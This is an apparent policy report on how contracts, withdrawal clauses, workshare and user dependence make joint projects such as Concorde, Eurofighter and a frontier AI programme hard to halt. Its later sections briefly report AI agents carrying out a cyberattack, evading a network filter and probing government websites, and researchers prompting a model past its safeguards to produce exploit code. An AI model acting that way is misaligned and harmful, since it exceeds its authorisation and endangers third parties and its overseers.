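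A Labour government took office in October 1964 and decided almost at once to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, learned of the decision on his third day and failed to talk the Cabinet out of it. The government published its wish to "re-examine urgently" the project before it had properly consulted the French. The following month, according to Hansard (1964), a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government had decided only to ask France for a review.

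Jenkins recalled firm advice from the government's law officers that Britain would lose if France sued at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, and that the damages might be about £200 million, a figure Denza had researched. The precedents required a country that broke a treaty to make good the other's losses, so France could finish the aircraft and take the credit while Britain still paid half the bill. This is the *L* = *C* case, but the damages may have exceeded Britain's share of the cost. A secret June 1964 brief, published in The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister*, put the cost at £275 million or more (the transcript prints "billion", evidently by mistake). If that covered both countries, Britain's half was about £138 million, so leaving would have cost more than staying even if the aircraft was worth nothing. *A treaty too far?* (Johnman and Lynch,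 2002) reports that people made this argument at the time.

Jenkins was quoting from memory after 34 years, and Denza told him that the figure "floated as the plane cost went up". Jenkins also described political damage that no legal estimate would include. Voters would have seen the £200 million as money thrown away, and opponents would have brought it up in every later argument about public spending, while hardly anyone would have noticed the money saved by not building the aircraft.

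In January 1965 the government gave in, and Jenkins told the Commons it would stand by the treaty. He later heard hints from a high level that France had been about to accept cancellation, though he could not verify them, and he thought a confidential approach could have arranged "a quiet funeral". Handel Davies, who had led technical work on the British side and knew the French officials well, was sure they were ready to go to court, though he could not speak for their ministers. Nobody seriously proposed paying France part of the £200 million to agree to stop, and Jenkins doubted that this would have worked.

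Britain spent the next ten years trying to add a way to leave the Concorde agreement. *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* (Kossoff, 1999) reports that in 1968 Benn, the technology minister, sought a tacit understanding with his French counterpart that the two governments could end the project if development costs passed £600 million. The two ministers exchanged letters agreeing to judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. By the end of 1969 their governments disagreed about what the letters meant, according to Cabinet papers cited in Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*. Britain thought it could cancel an aircraft that would lose money, while France wanted to continue regardless of the forecasts. When an MP asked whether the government would seek a clause allowing either side to leave with three months' notice, the minister answered only "No" (Hansard, *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement*).

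In July 1970 the attorney-general told Britain's new Conservative Cabinet that the damages for leaving Concorde could be from £40 million to £230 million. A range that wide makes the calculation hard, because a partner could rationally leave at the low end and stay at the high end. Edward Heath, the prime minister, kept Concorde going. He did not want to be taken to court, and he was also negotiating to join the European Economic Community, which he could hardly do while fighting with France.

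By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that Concorde was commercially unviable, Owen writes. Labour had returned to power, and its Cabinet wanted to cancel the project with French consent. In June, Sakade reports, Harold Wilson asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, how France would respond to a request to cancel. Chirac rejected the idea. He wanted three more aircraft than the 16 already planned, and the French government was worried about jobs in Toulouse and about appearing to give in to American pressure. The following month Wilson and the French president agreed to finish the 16 and build no more.

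Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than paying France would have, but he doesn't show his calculations. Owen estimates that the project eventually cost British taxpayers about £880 million. Britain had yet to spend most of that in 1964, so paying £200 million in damages looks like the better deal, even allowing for the high inflation of the 1970s. But France could have claimed more as the costs rose, and Britain did get some aircraft and industrial skill for its money. The comparison is much less clear by the 1970s, because Britain had already spent so much of the money.

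### Sunk costs and the people who approved them

British ministers continued with Concorde because they feared a court case and a break with France. In September 1970 the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, advised them that even if they wrote off everything spent so far, they would lose whatever they spent from then on. That is the correct way to treat sunk costs, and ministers understood it. Some people call the sunk-cost fallacy the "Concorde fallacy", but the Cabinet papers give only weak support to the idea that Britain committed it.

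Sunk costs do mislead people, though, and one experiment suggests the effect is stronger when they made the failed choice themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play the financial manager of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should get extra research money, while the rest were told that someone else had chosen. Each student then heard that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave it less than $10 million. Staw called this pattern escalation of commitment and explained it as self-justification, since putting in more money let the students avoid admitting that they had been wrong.

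The students weren't spending real money and had no colleagues or voters to answer to, so we can't infer much about a cabinet from the size of the effect. The difference between the groups is more useful, because it suggests that people who inherit a programme will find it easier to stop than people who approved it. This is consistent with what happened in 1964, when Labour ministers inherited Concorde and tried to cancel it within days. They had no earlier decision to justify, but they failed because the treaty was still in force.

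In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2010), Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied lock-in on two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed line towards Belgium. They looked for sunk costs, pressure to justify earlier choices, escalating commitment and the loss of alternatives, and found that decision-makers had in effect committed themselves well before the formal decision to build. Two railways are too few to show how common this is. But if it happens in AI programmes, a review scheduled for the day ministers approve the main contract may come too late, because officials may already have dropped the alternatives. The Concorde draft went from a £50,000 study to a production commitment in less than five months.

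### MEADS

The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) was a joint American, German and Italian project to replace older anti-aircraft missiles, mainly the Patriot. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1998) reports that France had been part of the plan but dropped out for budget reasons before the partners signed their memorandum of understanding in May 1996. The United States paid 58% of the cost, Germany 25% and Italy 17%.

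By 2011 the start of production had slipped from 2007 to 2018 at the earliest, and Washington decided not to buy the system but to keep paying for its development. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011), officials had considered ending the project immediately, paying what the United States had already agreed to pay, or adding enough money to complete development. They ruled out completing it, which would have taken at least $974 million on top of existing commitments. Instead of stopping, they chose to spend about $804 million more, up to the spending ceiling in the agreement, on prototypes and tests. SpaceNews quoted Robert Hale, the Pentagon's comptroller, as explaining, "We will let the program run out so we don't incur any termination liability."

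The decision depended heavily on an uncertain estimate of the termination costs. The fact sheet has no figure for them, but *$2B Plus Cost Rise Doomed MEADS* (2011) puts them at up to $1 billion. If the United States had paid all of that, leaving would have cost it nearly $200 million more than staying, before counting any benefit from the tests. If it had paid half, staying would have made sense only if the tests and the partners' goodwill were worth over $300 million.

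The gap narrowed the next year. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon had told Congress withdrawal would cost an estimated $348 million, about $53 million less than the $400.9 million it wanted for the final year of work. But Germany and Italy had refused to restructure the project, and the Pentagon warned that they might treat non-payment as unilateral withdrawal. European officials raised the possibility of penalty payments, according to the Atlantic Council. Defense Daily's *German Defense Minister Sees Consequences If MEADS Funding Lost* reports that Germany's defence minister wrote to his American counterpart about "unintended consequences". In March 2013 Congress provided $381 million to finish the work, according to CSIS's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS)*.

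For about three years, the United States paid to develop a weapon it had decided not to buy. This comes close to the definition of lock-in, but it had an end date, because each partner had promised money only up to a fixed ceiling and the agreement was due to expire in 2014. When costs rose past the ceiling, the project could continue only if the partners amended the agreement, so the United States could stop paying by refusing to amend it. Under the Concorde treaty, Britain and France shared overruns equally and without limit, so Britain needed French consent to stop paying. I think this difference matters more than the size of the termination fees in either case.

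### What withdrawal clauses allow

Other joint projects have explicit rules for leaving. The table compares the Concorde treaty with the agreements for the International Space Station, CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The last row covers Decision (EU) 2022/2481, the law on European digital infrastructure consortia. The new European AI laboratory is planned as one of these consortia.

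| Agreement | When a partner may leave | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde treaty (1962) | No provision | No provision |
| ITER Agreement (2006) | Once the agreement has been in force for ten years; the host may not leave | Its full share of construction, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
| Space Station agreement (1998) | At any time, with a year's notice | Whatever the partners negotiate; Canada must ensure that the United States can keep using its equipment |
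| CERN Convention (1953) | At the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice | Its contributions until then |
| EU consortium rules (2022) | Each consortium's statutes decide | By default, its liability for the consortium's debts stops at its contributions |

The partner in the worked example loses €1.5 billion by staying. Under ITER's rule, it would have to pay for construction even if it left, so it would stay. Under CERN's rule, leaving would cost it between one and two years of contributions, depending on when it gave notice. It would leave if it could give notice in December, when it would owe about €1 billion more, but by January it would owe nearly €2 billion and staying would be cheaper.

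The clause about Canada deals with a different problem. Some contributions, such as the robotic arm Canada built for the station, are too important to take home. A country that hosts an AI programme's main data centre would be in a similar position, and its partners would probably demand a promise that the machines keep running after it leaves. That promise would protect the programme but take away the host's best means of stopping it.

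The EU rules let the founders of the European Future AI Initiative choose almost any of these arrangements. The default limit on debts helps, but the statutes will have to settle whether a state that leaves must keep supplying the computing time it promised.

### Why partners make leaving expensive

Governments have a good reason to write these clauses. Suppose three partners plan a €12 billion system, and each would pay €4 billion for a benefit worth €4.5 billion. If one leaves without paying, the other two would each have to pay €6 billion for the same benefit, so they will give up as well. A government that foresees this may refuse to join. An exit payment lets each partner invest without trusting that the others will never change their minds.

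In June 1967 France left a joint project with Britain to build a combat aircraft, and Britain had to find another way to get the aircraft it needed (History Today, *Getting European Defence Projects Off the Ground*). Philip Jones, a former director-general of Concorde, told the seminar in Owen that Britain had also left a break clause out of the agreement on ELDO, a European rocket programme, to stop its partners from leaving.

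This is a strong argument for some exit cost, but not for an unlimited one. The payment only needs to cover the harm that leaving does to the others, which the partners can estimate and set as a figure in advance. Not every joint project needs a high barrier to leaving. CERN kept operating after Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. Forethought describes another compromise at Intelsat, where the founders signed interim terms and promised to renegotiate them, on condition that the new agreement safeguarded the money members had invested.

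Making it hard to leave may also make the project safer. If leaving is easy, the governments most worried about a system may go first, leaving those least likely to vote for a halt. A partner that leaves a dangerous AI project is still exposed to the danger if the others finish the system, whereas one that leaves a bad airliner project escapes the losses. The worried governments would therefore gain little by leaving and may do better to stay and vote.

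Making it expensive for a partner to leave is much easier to defend if members can stop the work without leaving. If a few partners can block a halt, a partner that wants one must keep paying for the system as long as it stays, and threatening to withdraw its money or chips may be the only pressure it can still apply.

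## Checking purchase commitments and the industries that live on them

Partners in a joint programme also owe money to its suppliers. In a frontier AI programme, much of this money is for computing capacity, which the partners may have to secure with purchase commitments. These are binding promises to buy a stated quantity of goods, services or computing capacity later.

### How an order creates a lobby

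A supplier with a ten-year order hires staff and puts up buildings. Banks lend to it because they expect the order to cover the repayments, and local politicians start to count on the jobs. If the buyer later considers stopping, each of these groups can ask its own government to object.

A deal from October 2026 shows how far the effects can spread. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company in a $63 billion deal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. The new company will buy chips and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must cover the difference.

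If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed $40 billion, and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $9 billion to bring their recovery up to the guaranteed $29 billion. The lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom and the lenders don't decide how Anthropic trains its models, but they would have a strong interest in its decision to stop.

Cutting an order can also save less than the buyer expects. If a factory has fixed costs of €100 million a year, cutting its annual order from ten aircraft to five raises the fixed cost per aircraft from €10 million to €20 million. Britain faced this problem in 2010, when it decided to retire one type of combat jet early and reduce its fleet of another. *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, explains that the Ministry of Defence had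 long-standing agreements that let British contractors recover their overheads. The ministry forecast that the contractors' hourly labour charge would rise 19% by 2014 unless they restructured. Much of that increase could have been added to the cost of the Typhoon, the jet Britain was still buying.

The partners in a joint programme also have to decide whose companies get the orders. They can divide the work in proportion to payment, so a country that pays a quarter of the cost gets a quarter of the work. Or they can award contracts on merit, in which case that country could win nothing. Proportional workshare is easier to defend in a national parliament, but it usually costs more because some of the work goes to companies that would have lost a competition.

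Proportional workshare gives every partner something to protect, but merit awards can make the programme harder to stop by giving a few governments much more to lose, at least when a halt needs a large majority. Merit awards could put all the main suppliers in three of nine countries, the case in which a six-vote rule for halting had less than a 5% chance of success. If the partners instead spread the work evenly, each has a milder reason to object. Each partner's chance of voting to halt would have to fall from 60% to about 34% before the programme became equally hard to stop.

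### Eurofighter

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain began developing the Eurofighter Typhoon together in the mid-1980s. They share production and support work in proportion to the number of aircraft each is buying, and each has its own final assembly line. A government therefore has a reason to promise a large order at the start and not to reduce it later, because the size of its order affects how much work its factories can claim.

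The four governments originally agreed on 620 aircraft, including 232 for Britain. By 2011 they had contracts for 472, of which Britain was keeping 160. All four had become less willing or less able to buy, but Britain cut its order by 31%, while the other three together cut theirs by 20%. Britain's share of the partners' total fell from 37% to 34%, although it was still the largest buyer.

Britain reduced its order from 232 Typhoons to 160 in two ways. In 2007 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 72 Typhoons, and Britain let it have 24 that were meant for the Royal Air Force. Two years later the partners signed contracts for the third batch, in which Britain took 40 aircraft, but 24 of these replaced the ones that had gone to Saudi Arabia, so Britain added only 16 to its planned fleet. The other 48 aircraft in the reduction would have formed the final part of the third batch, called Tranche 3B. FlightGlobal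 reported in 2011 that Britain had said it intended to renege on its commitment to buy them.

According to The Register (2011), a British technology news site, Britain was already contractually obliged to take 184 aircraft, but the Saudi sale let it keep only 160 without breaching its agreements with industry or the other partners. The factories still had the same amount of work. Britain could drop the final 48 more easily because the partners had not yet signed a production contract for them, whatever they had agreed in the 1990s.

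Even so, Britain saved very little compared with its original budget. The National Audit Office put the cost of producing the smaller fleet at £13.5 billion, the amount ministers had approved for all 232 aircraft. Development cost another £6.7 billion, and would have cost the same however many aircraft Britain bought. That works out at about £29 million per aircraft for a fleet of 232, and about £42 million for a fleet of 160. Including development, the cost per aircraft had risen by 75%.

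Selling the aircraft abroad also brought new obligations. Britain agreed to help train its export customers' pilots, but the Typhoon programme received no extra money for this. The auditors calculated that the flying hours involved could have kept two British pilots fully trained in one year and four in the next. Similarly, a partner in an AI programme might reduce its losses by selling its unwanted share of a system to another government, but one more government would then want the system to continue.

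By 2010, Britain planned to retire its 53 oldest Typhoons by 2019, only four years after the last new one was due to arrive. Budget cuts explain this plan at least as well as the idea that Britain had ordered surplus aircraft just to keep its promises, because the ministry admitted that the remaining 107 might be too few for its tasks.

The sharing arrangements also made the aircraft slow to change, because the four governments had to agree on every major upgrade. Britain added a ground-attack capability to its earliest Typhoons on its own in about four years. A similar upgrade to the second batch needed everyone's consent, and the auditors expected it to take about seven years. The second upgrade also cost much more, £445 million compared with £119 million, so the need for agreement explains only part of the difference in time.

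This matters for AI because restricting a system can require changing it. For example, if a safety team found that a model needed new limits on its use of outside tools, it would want to add them within days. But if the programme had divided its software among national contractors, each with a guaranteed share, several companies and governments might have to agree to the change first.

The National Audit Office attributed £2.2 billion of Britain's £3.5 billion cost increase mainly to the collaborative arrangements, obligations to partners and complex technology, and said rigid workshare rules had made the problem worse. It couldn't separate these causes. Britain is now developing another fighter with Italy and Japan, and *Global Combat Air Program GCAP* (2025) recommends that the partners allow workshare to change within a clearly defined framework. That should make the aircraft cheaper,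 but a partner that can gain work by staying involved may still be reluctant to cut its order.

### The F-35 after Turkey

The F-35 is an American-led fighter programme in which companies from the partner countries are supposed to compete for work instead of receiving guaranteed shares. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft's development, and Turkish companies won contracts for many of the parts. In July 2019 the United States suspended Turkey from the programme because it had bought a Russian air defence system, the S-400. Turkey could no longer buy or operate the aircraft.

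Removing Turkish companies from the supply chain took much longer. They made 1,005 parts, some of which had no other supplier, according to Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule*. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, had hoped to stop contracting with them by March 2020, but the Pentagon decided to keep accepting their parts until deliveries under the fourteenth production contract ended, in about 2022. BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit* reports that an American official told auditors this would avoid delays and the extra cost of setting up new suppliers.

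By the spring of 2020 the programme had found new sources for all 1,005 parts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that production of 15 key parts was still too slow. Those parts are less than 2% of the total, but a single missing part can hold up an aircraft.

The F-35 had serious supply problems before Turkey left, so not every delay can be blamed on the removal. Airforce Technology reports that late deliveries of components rose from 2,000 to 10,000 between August 2017 and July 2019, the month Turkey was suspended. About 60% of the parts shortages came from 20 suppliers.

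For about three years, then, the programme planned to keep buying parts from Turkish companies even though it no longer allowed Turkey to have the aircraft. The suspension shows that the other partners can carry on after one is removed. It also shows that a partner may achieve little by threatening to leave. Turkey could have delayed the F-35 and raised its costs by withholding parts, but the other countries had enough money and suppliers to replace it.

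Some partners in an AI programme might be harder to replace. A country that hosted half of the chips could take them out of service immediately, while one that supplied only software engineers would have little power to delay the work. The United States also has unusual power as leader of the F-35 programme. If no partner dominated a programme, the others might have to negotiate for a long time before agreeing to expel a member.

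### What AI companies have promised to buy

No joint frontier programme has published orders on the scale of those placed by the largest AI companies, so private contracts are the best guide to what one might have to sign. Anthropic disclosed its contracts in unusual detail before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest was spread over the years to 2045.

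The terms differ greatly between suppliers. The table combines figures from the 2 November filing, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), with lease terms from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only after a default |
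| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, Mint's *Explained* reports. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and built a group of data centres, called Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models. If Anthropic stopped using the data centres, Amazon would still receive the minimum payment, but its investment in Anthropic could lose much of its value.

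The SpaceX contract looks almost as large but is much less binding. Under the original terms, agreed in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and either company could leave with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). After several expansions, the payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The $120.5 billion is a ceiling on the total, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Ninety days at the full rate would cost about $9.3 billion, less than 8% of that ceiling.

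The expansions also made the contract harder to leave in the short term. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. For the second of the two current agreements, it is March 2027. A short notice period does little to help a buyer that keeps postponing the earliest date for giving notice, and partners who review a contract every year could easily miss the change.

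SpaceX can also end the contract by giving notice, so both sides bear the risk. One customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that it was Anthropic. SpaceX would therefore have good reason to argue against a halt, though its contract gives it little protection if one happens.

Headlines about AI spending often combine firm obligations with spending that may never happen. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. Subtracting this from the $895.4 billion disclosed on 2 November leaves about $680 billion. The conditional part matters little in the near term because only $4.3 billion of it was due by September 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

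Anthropic expected to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, which it left out of its total, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Before the company published a figure, MarketWatch had estimated its potential spending at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that estimate as fixed liabilities, because it combines arrangements with very different terms.

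OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is part of a plan of similar size called Stargate. CNA describes it as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The companies hope to build on that scale, but we can't tell from the figure how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped. Someone assessing a joint AI programme also needs to see the contracts, because a minister may announce €50 billion of computing capacity when the partners have so far promised to pay for only €5 billion.

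### What a halt costs the buyer

Suppose a programme pays €2 billion a year for computing capacity, and the contract requires it to pay at least 80% of that even if it uses nothing. If it halts for six months, it must pay €0.8 billion for machines that it isn't using. More generally, the cost of idle capacity is

*m* × *P* × *t* × (1 − *r*)

where *m* is the minimum share of the price, *P* is the yearly price, *t* is the length of the halt in years, and *r* is the share of the minimum payment that the programme recovers by putting the capacity to other use. If it finds equally valuable work for three-quarters of the capacity, the cost falls to 0.8 × €2 billion × 0.5 × 0.25, or €0.2 billion. If that work is worth only half as much, the cost is €0.5 billion.

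The period over which the supplier measures the minimum can determine whether the buyer owes money for a halt. In the example, the buyer must meet the minimum in every half-year. If it only had to reach a total over ten years, it could halt for six months, use more capacity later, and owe nothing extra. The longer period wouldn't help if the programme never restarted.

Chips tie a buyer down less than an aircraft factory does because other people can use them. A Typhoon assembly line can build little except Typhoons, so Britain had to find someone who wanted that particular aircraft. The same graphics processors can train one company's model and then run another's. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that in 2026 SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, so it rented the site to Anthropic, a direct competitor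 of its Grok models. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised AI chips are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A joint programme might also have trouble renting out a highly secure data centre, especially one that still held secret model weights. If a dangerous discovery made several developers stop at once, they would all look for other uses for their chips, and the price would probably collapse.

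Reuse also limits what a halt achieves. If the partners want to stop one dangerous model, they may not mind if somebody else uses the chips for weather forecasts. But if they want to slow down AI development as a whole, renting the chips to a competitor could defeat the purpose by helping it build the next system, even though this might be the cheapest way to halt their own.

A company that sells access to its models can also reuse the chips itself. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It didn't have enough capacity to meet customer demand, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If it had paused training, it could have used many of its training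 machines to serve waiting customers.

That makes pausing training much cheaper than switching off the models. If Anthropic withdrew its models from sale, it would lose its revenue, leave more chips idle and still owe its suppliers. A government laboratory with no customers could also pause training, but some of its machines would sit idle because nobody would be waiting to use the spare capacity.

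Over the longer term, Anthropic is under pressure to grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. It can pay for them only if its sales keep rising, and new models are an important way to raise them. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, about twice what it owed under these commitments over the following year, so it could probably afford a six-month halt. But Infobae puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion, which it could not pay from its reserves.

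### When AI companies stopped

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 despite its spending plans. In July a group of its AI agents probably carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. According to the company's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August.

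A month later OpenAI announced a much broader pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

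OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, that large orders make it impossible for a developer to stop. However, they were all restrictions rather than cancellations, and the August pause was short. Under the €2 billion contract in the example, two weeks of completely idle capacity would cost about €62 million. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since customers and regulators were likely to punish it for another attack. We can infer little from its pauses about how it would respond to a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident, or to a request to stop for two years.

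Anthropic's experience suggests that competition may worry AI companies more than unused chips do. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Less than two months later the company disclosed its $900.9 billion of commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. This is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors, but it fits Anthropic's public position that the industry should act together.

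A single government can also impose a stop on a company it has legal power over. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the American government forced Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 model over domestic cybersecurity concerns, using export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Anthropic's large orders didn't prevent the shutdown, but the product line survived, and the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by September.

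### When the supplier's government has a vote

OpenAI's pauses show that purchase commitments alone don't necessarily prevent a halt. But its suppliers had no formal vote on whether a training run continued, so the pauses don't show what would happen if a supplier's government had a veto.

Minimum payments make a halt more expensive for the governments that vote on it, but reduce the pressure on them from the supplier. In the earlier example, the supplier would normally receive €1 billion over six months. With an 80% minimum, it still gets €0.8 billion during a halt, so it loses only €0.2 billion and has less reason to complain. Without a minimum, it loses the whole €1 billion, and the partners save that amount. Which effect matters more will depend on whether the partners worry more about their budgets or about a company with thousands of employees in one minister's constituency.

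A joint AI project could support fewer jobs than a joint aerospace project. The National Audit Office reported an official estimate that the Typhoon directly supported 8,600 jobs in Britain. Leicht sketches a frontier AI project for the EU, Canada and Australia that would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres. He is not an expert on hardware and warns that his figures could be off by a lot. Most of the best AI chips come from American companies, so a large part of that money would leave the partner countries without creating many jobs there. The American suppliers could lobby the US government, which would have no vote in the project.

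Governments would probably try to have some of the money spent in their own countries. Leicht expects some treasuries to insist on local data centres, and he would spread the project's staff across several cities, partly to attract researchers and partly to reduce the risk of relying on one country. This would share out the tax revenue and the benefits for local technology companies. It could affect how governments vote in much the same way as a formal workshare rule would.

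Leicht also wants partners that leave too early to lose what they have put in, so that the United States can't easily lure them away with better terms. The same rule would penalise a government that left because it thought the system was dangerous. He presents his plan partly to show how much a serious attempt would require, and some readers may reasonably conclude that nobody should attempt it.

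Europe's existing project, the European Future AI Initiative, has not reached this stage. Its private partners are so far donors more than sellers. On 3 December 2026, a day after the initiative's launch, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that companies including Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW had promised to work together on AI projects that might yield up to €150 billion a year. That figure is a forecast of benefits and commits nobody to buy anything. The laboratory's founders can still decide how much capacity to order and whose companies will supply it before those suppliers have staff and loans that depend on the decision.

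## Finding out who depends on the system once it runs

When a system stops, its suppliers lose money and its users lose the work it was doing for them. If that work keeps a hospital or an army running, the users' governments may refuse to switch off a system they would readily have cancelled before launch. How hard a government resists will depend on how many users have no substitute, how long the others would need to switch, and what would fail in the meantime. These three factors make up a country's operational dependence on the system.

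### Measuring dependence

The number of users is a poor guide to how much people depend on the system. Millions of people may use it to draft letters they could easily write themselves, while a dozen analysts may use it to find intruders in government networks and have no other way to do it.

A better measure starts with a list of every use whose failure would cause serious harm. Officials then name the fallback for each use, which could be another model, an older program, or people with paper forms. Finally, they run a trial without the system and time how long the fallback takes to work. The results for an imaginary country might look like this:

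| Use | Fallback | How long the work can wait | How long switching takes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | Staff write them | 30 days | 1 day | None |
| Paying benefits | The previous model | 5 days | 12 days | 7 days |
| Sorting emergency calls | Operators with a checklist | 5 minutes | 2 hours | About 2 hours |
| Finding network intruders | None yet | 1 day | 90 days | 89 days |

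The total harm from switching the system off is roughly

Σ *h* × max(0, *s* − *w*)

where *s* is the time needed to switch, *w* is the time the work can wait, *h* is the harm done by each day of the gap, and the sum covers every use on the list. If late benefits cost claimants €2 million a day, the seven-day gap does €14 million of harm. If staff practised until they could switch in six days, the harm would fall to €2 million, and at five days it would disappear. The longest gap is not always the worst, because two hours without anyone sorting emergency calls could kill people, whereas 89 days without intruder detection might do no harm if nobody attacked.

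Making the list can be hard because software companies build on each other's products, so an office may not know that a program it bought relies on a particular AI model. American defence contractors had this problem in 2026, when the Pentagon told them to find and remove everything made by Anthropic (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

Testing one office at a time can also give a false sense of security. Suppose nine countries name the same older model as their fallback, but the machines running it can serve only three of them. Each country would pass a trial on its own, but in a real halt two-thirds of the requests would go unanswered. The programme could fix this by loading the older model onto the chips idled by the halt, as long as the problem was in the newer model and not in the data centre or the whole line of models.

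A short trial halt won't show every problem a long one would cause, since staff can put up with a backlog for a day if they know it will end. The trial can also cause harm, so it makes sense to begin with uses that can wait and to test emergency services only while the system is on standby. Someone other than the users should run the trial, because people who like a tool have a reason to exaggerate how badly they need it. The trial also needs repeating, because a system that nobody relies on in its first week may be indispensable after two years.

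### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the American government cut off a leading AI system within a week of its release. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which was for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

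On 12 June 2026, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models kept working.

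The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

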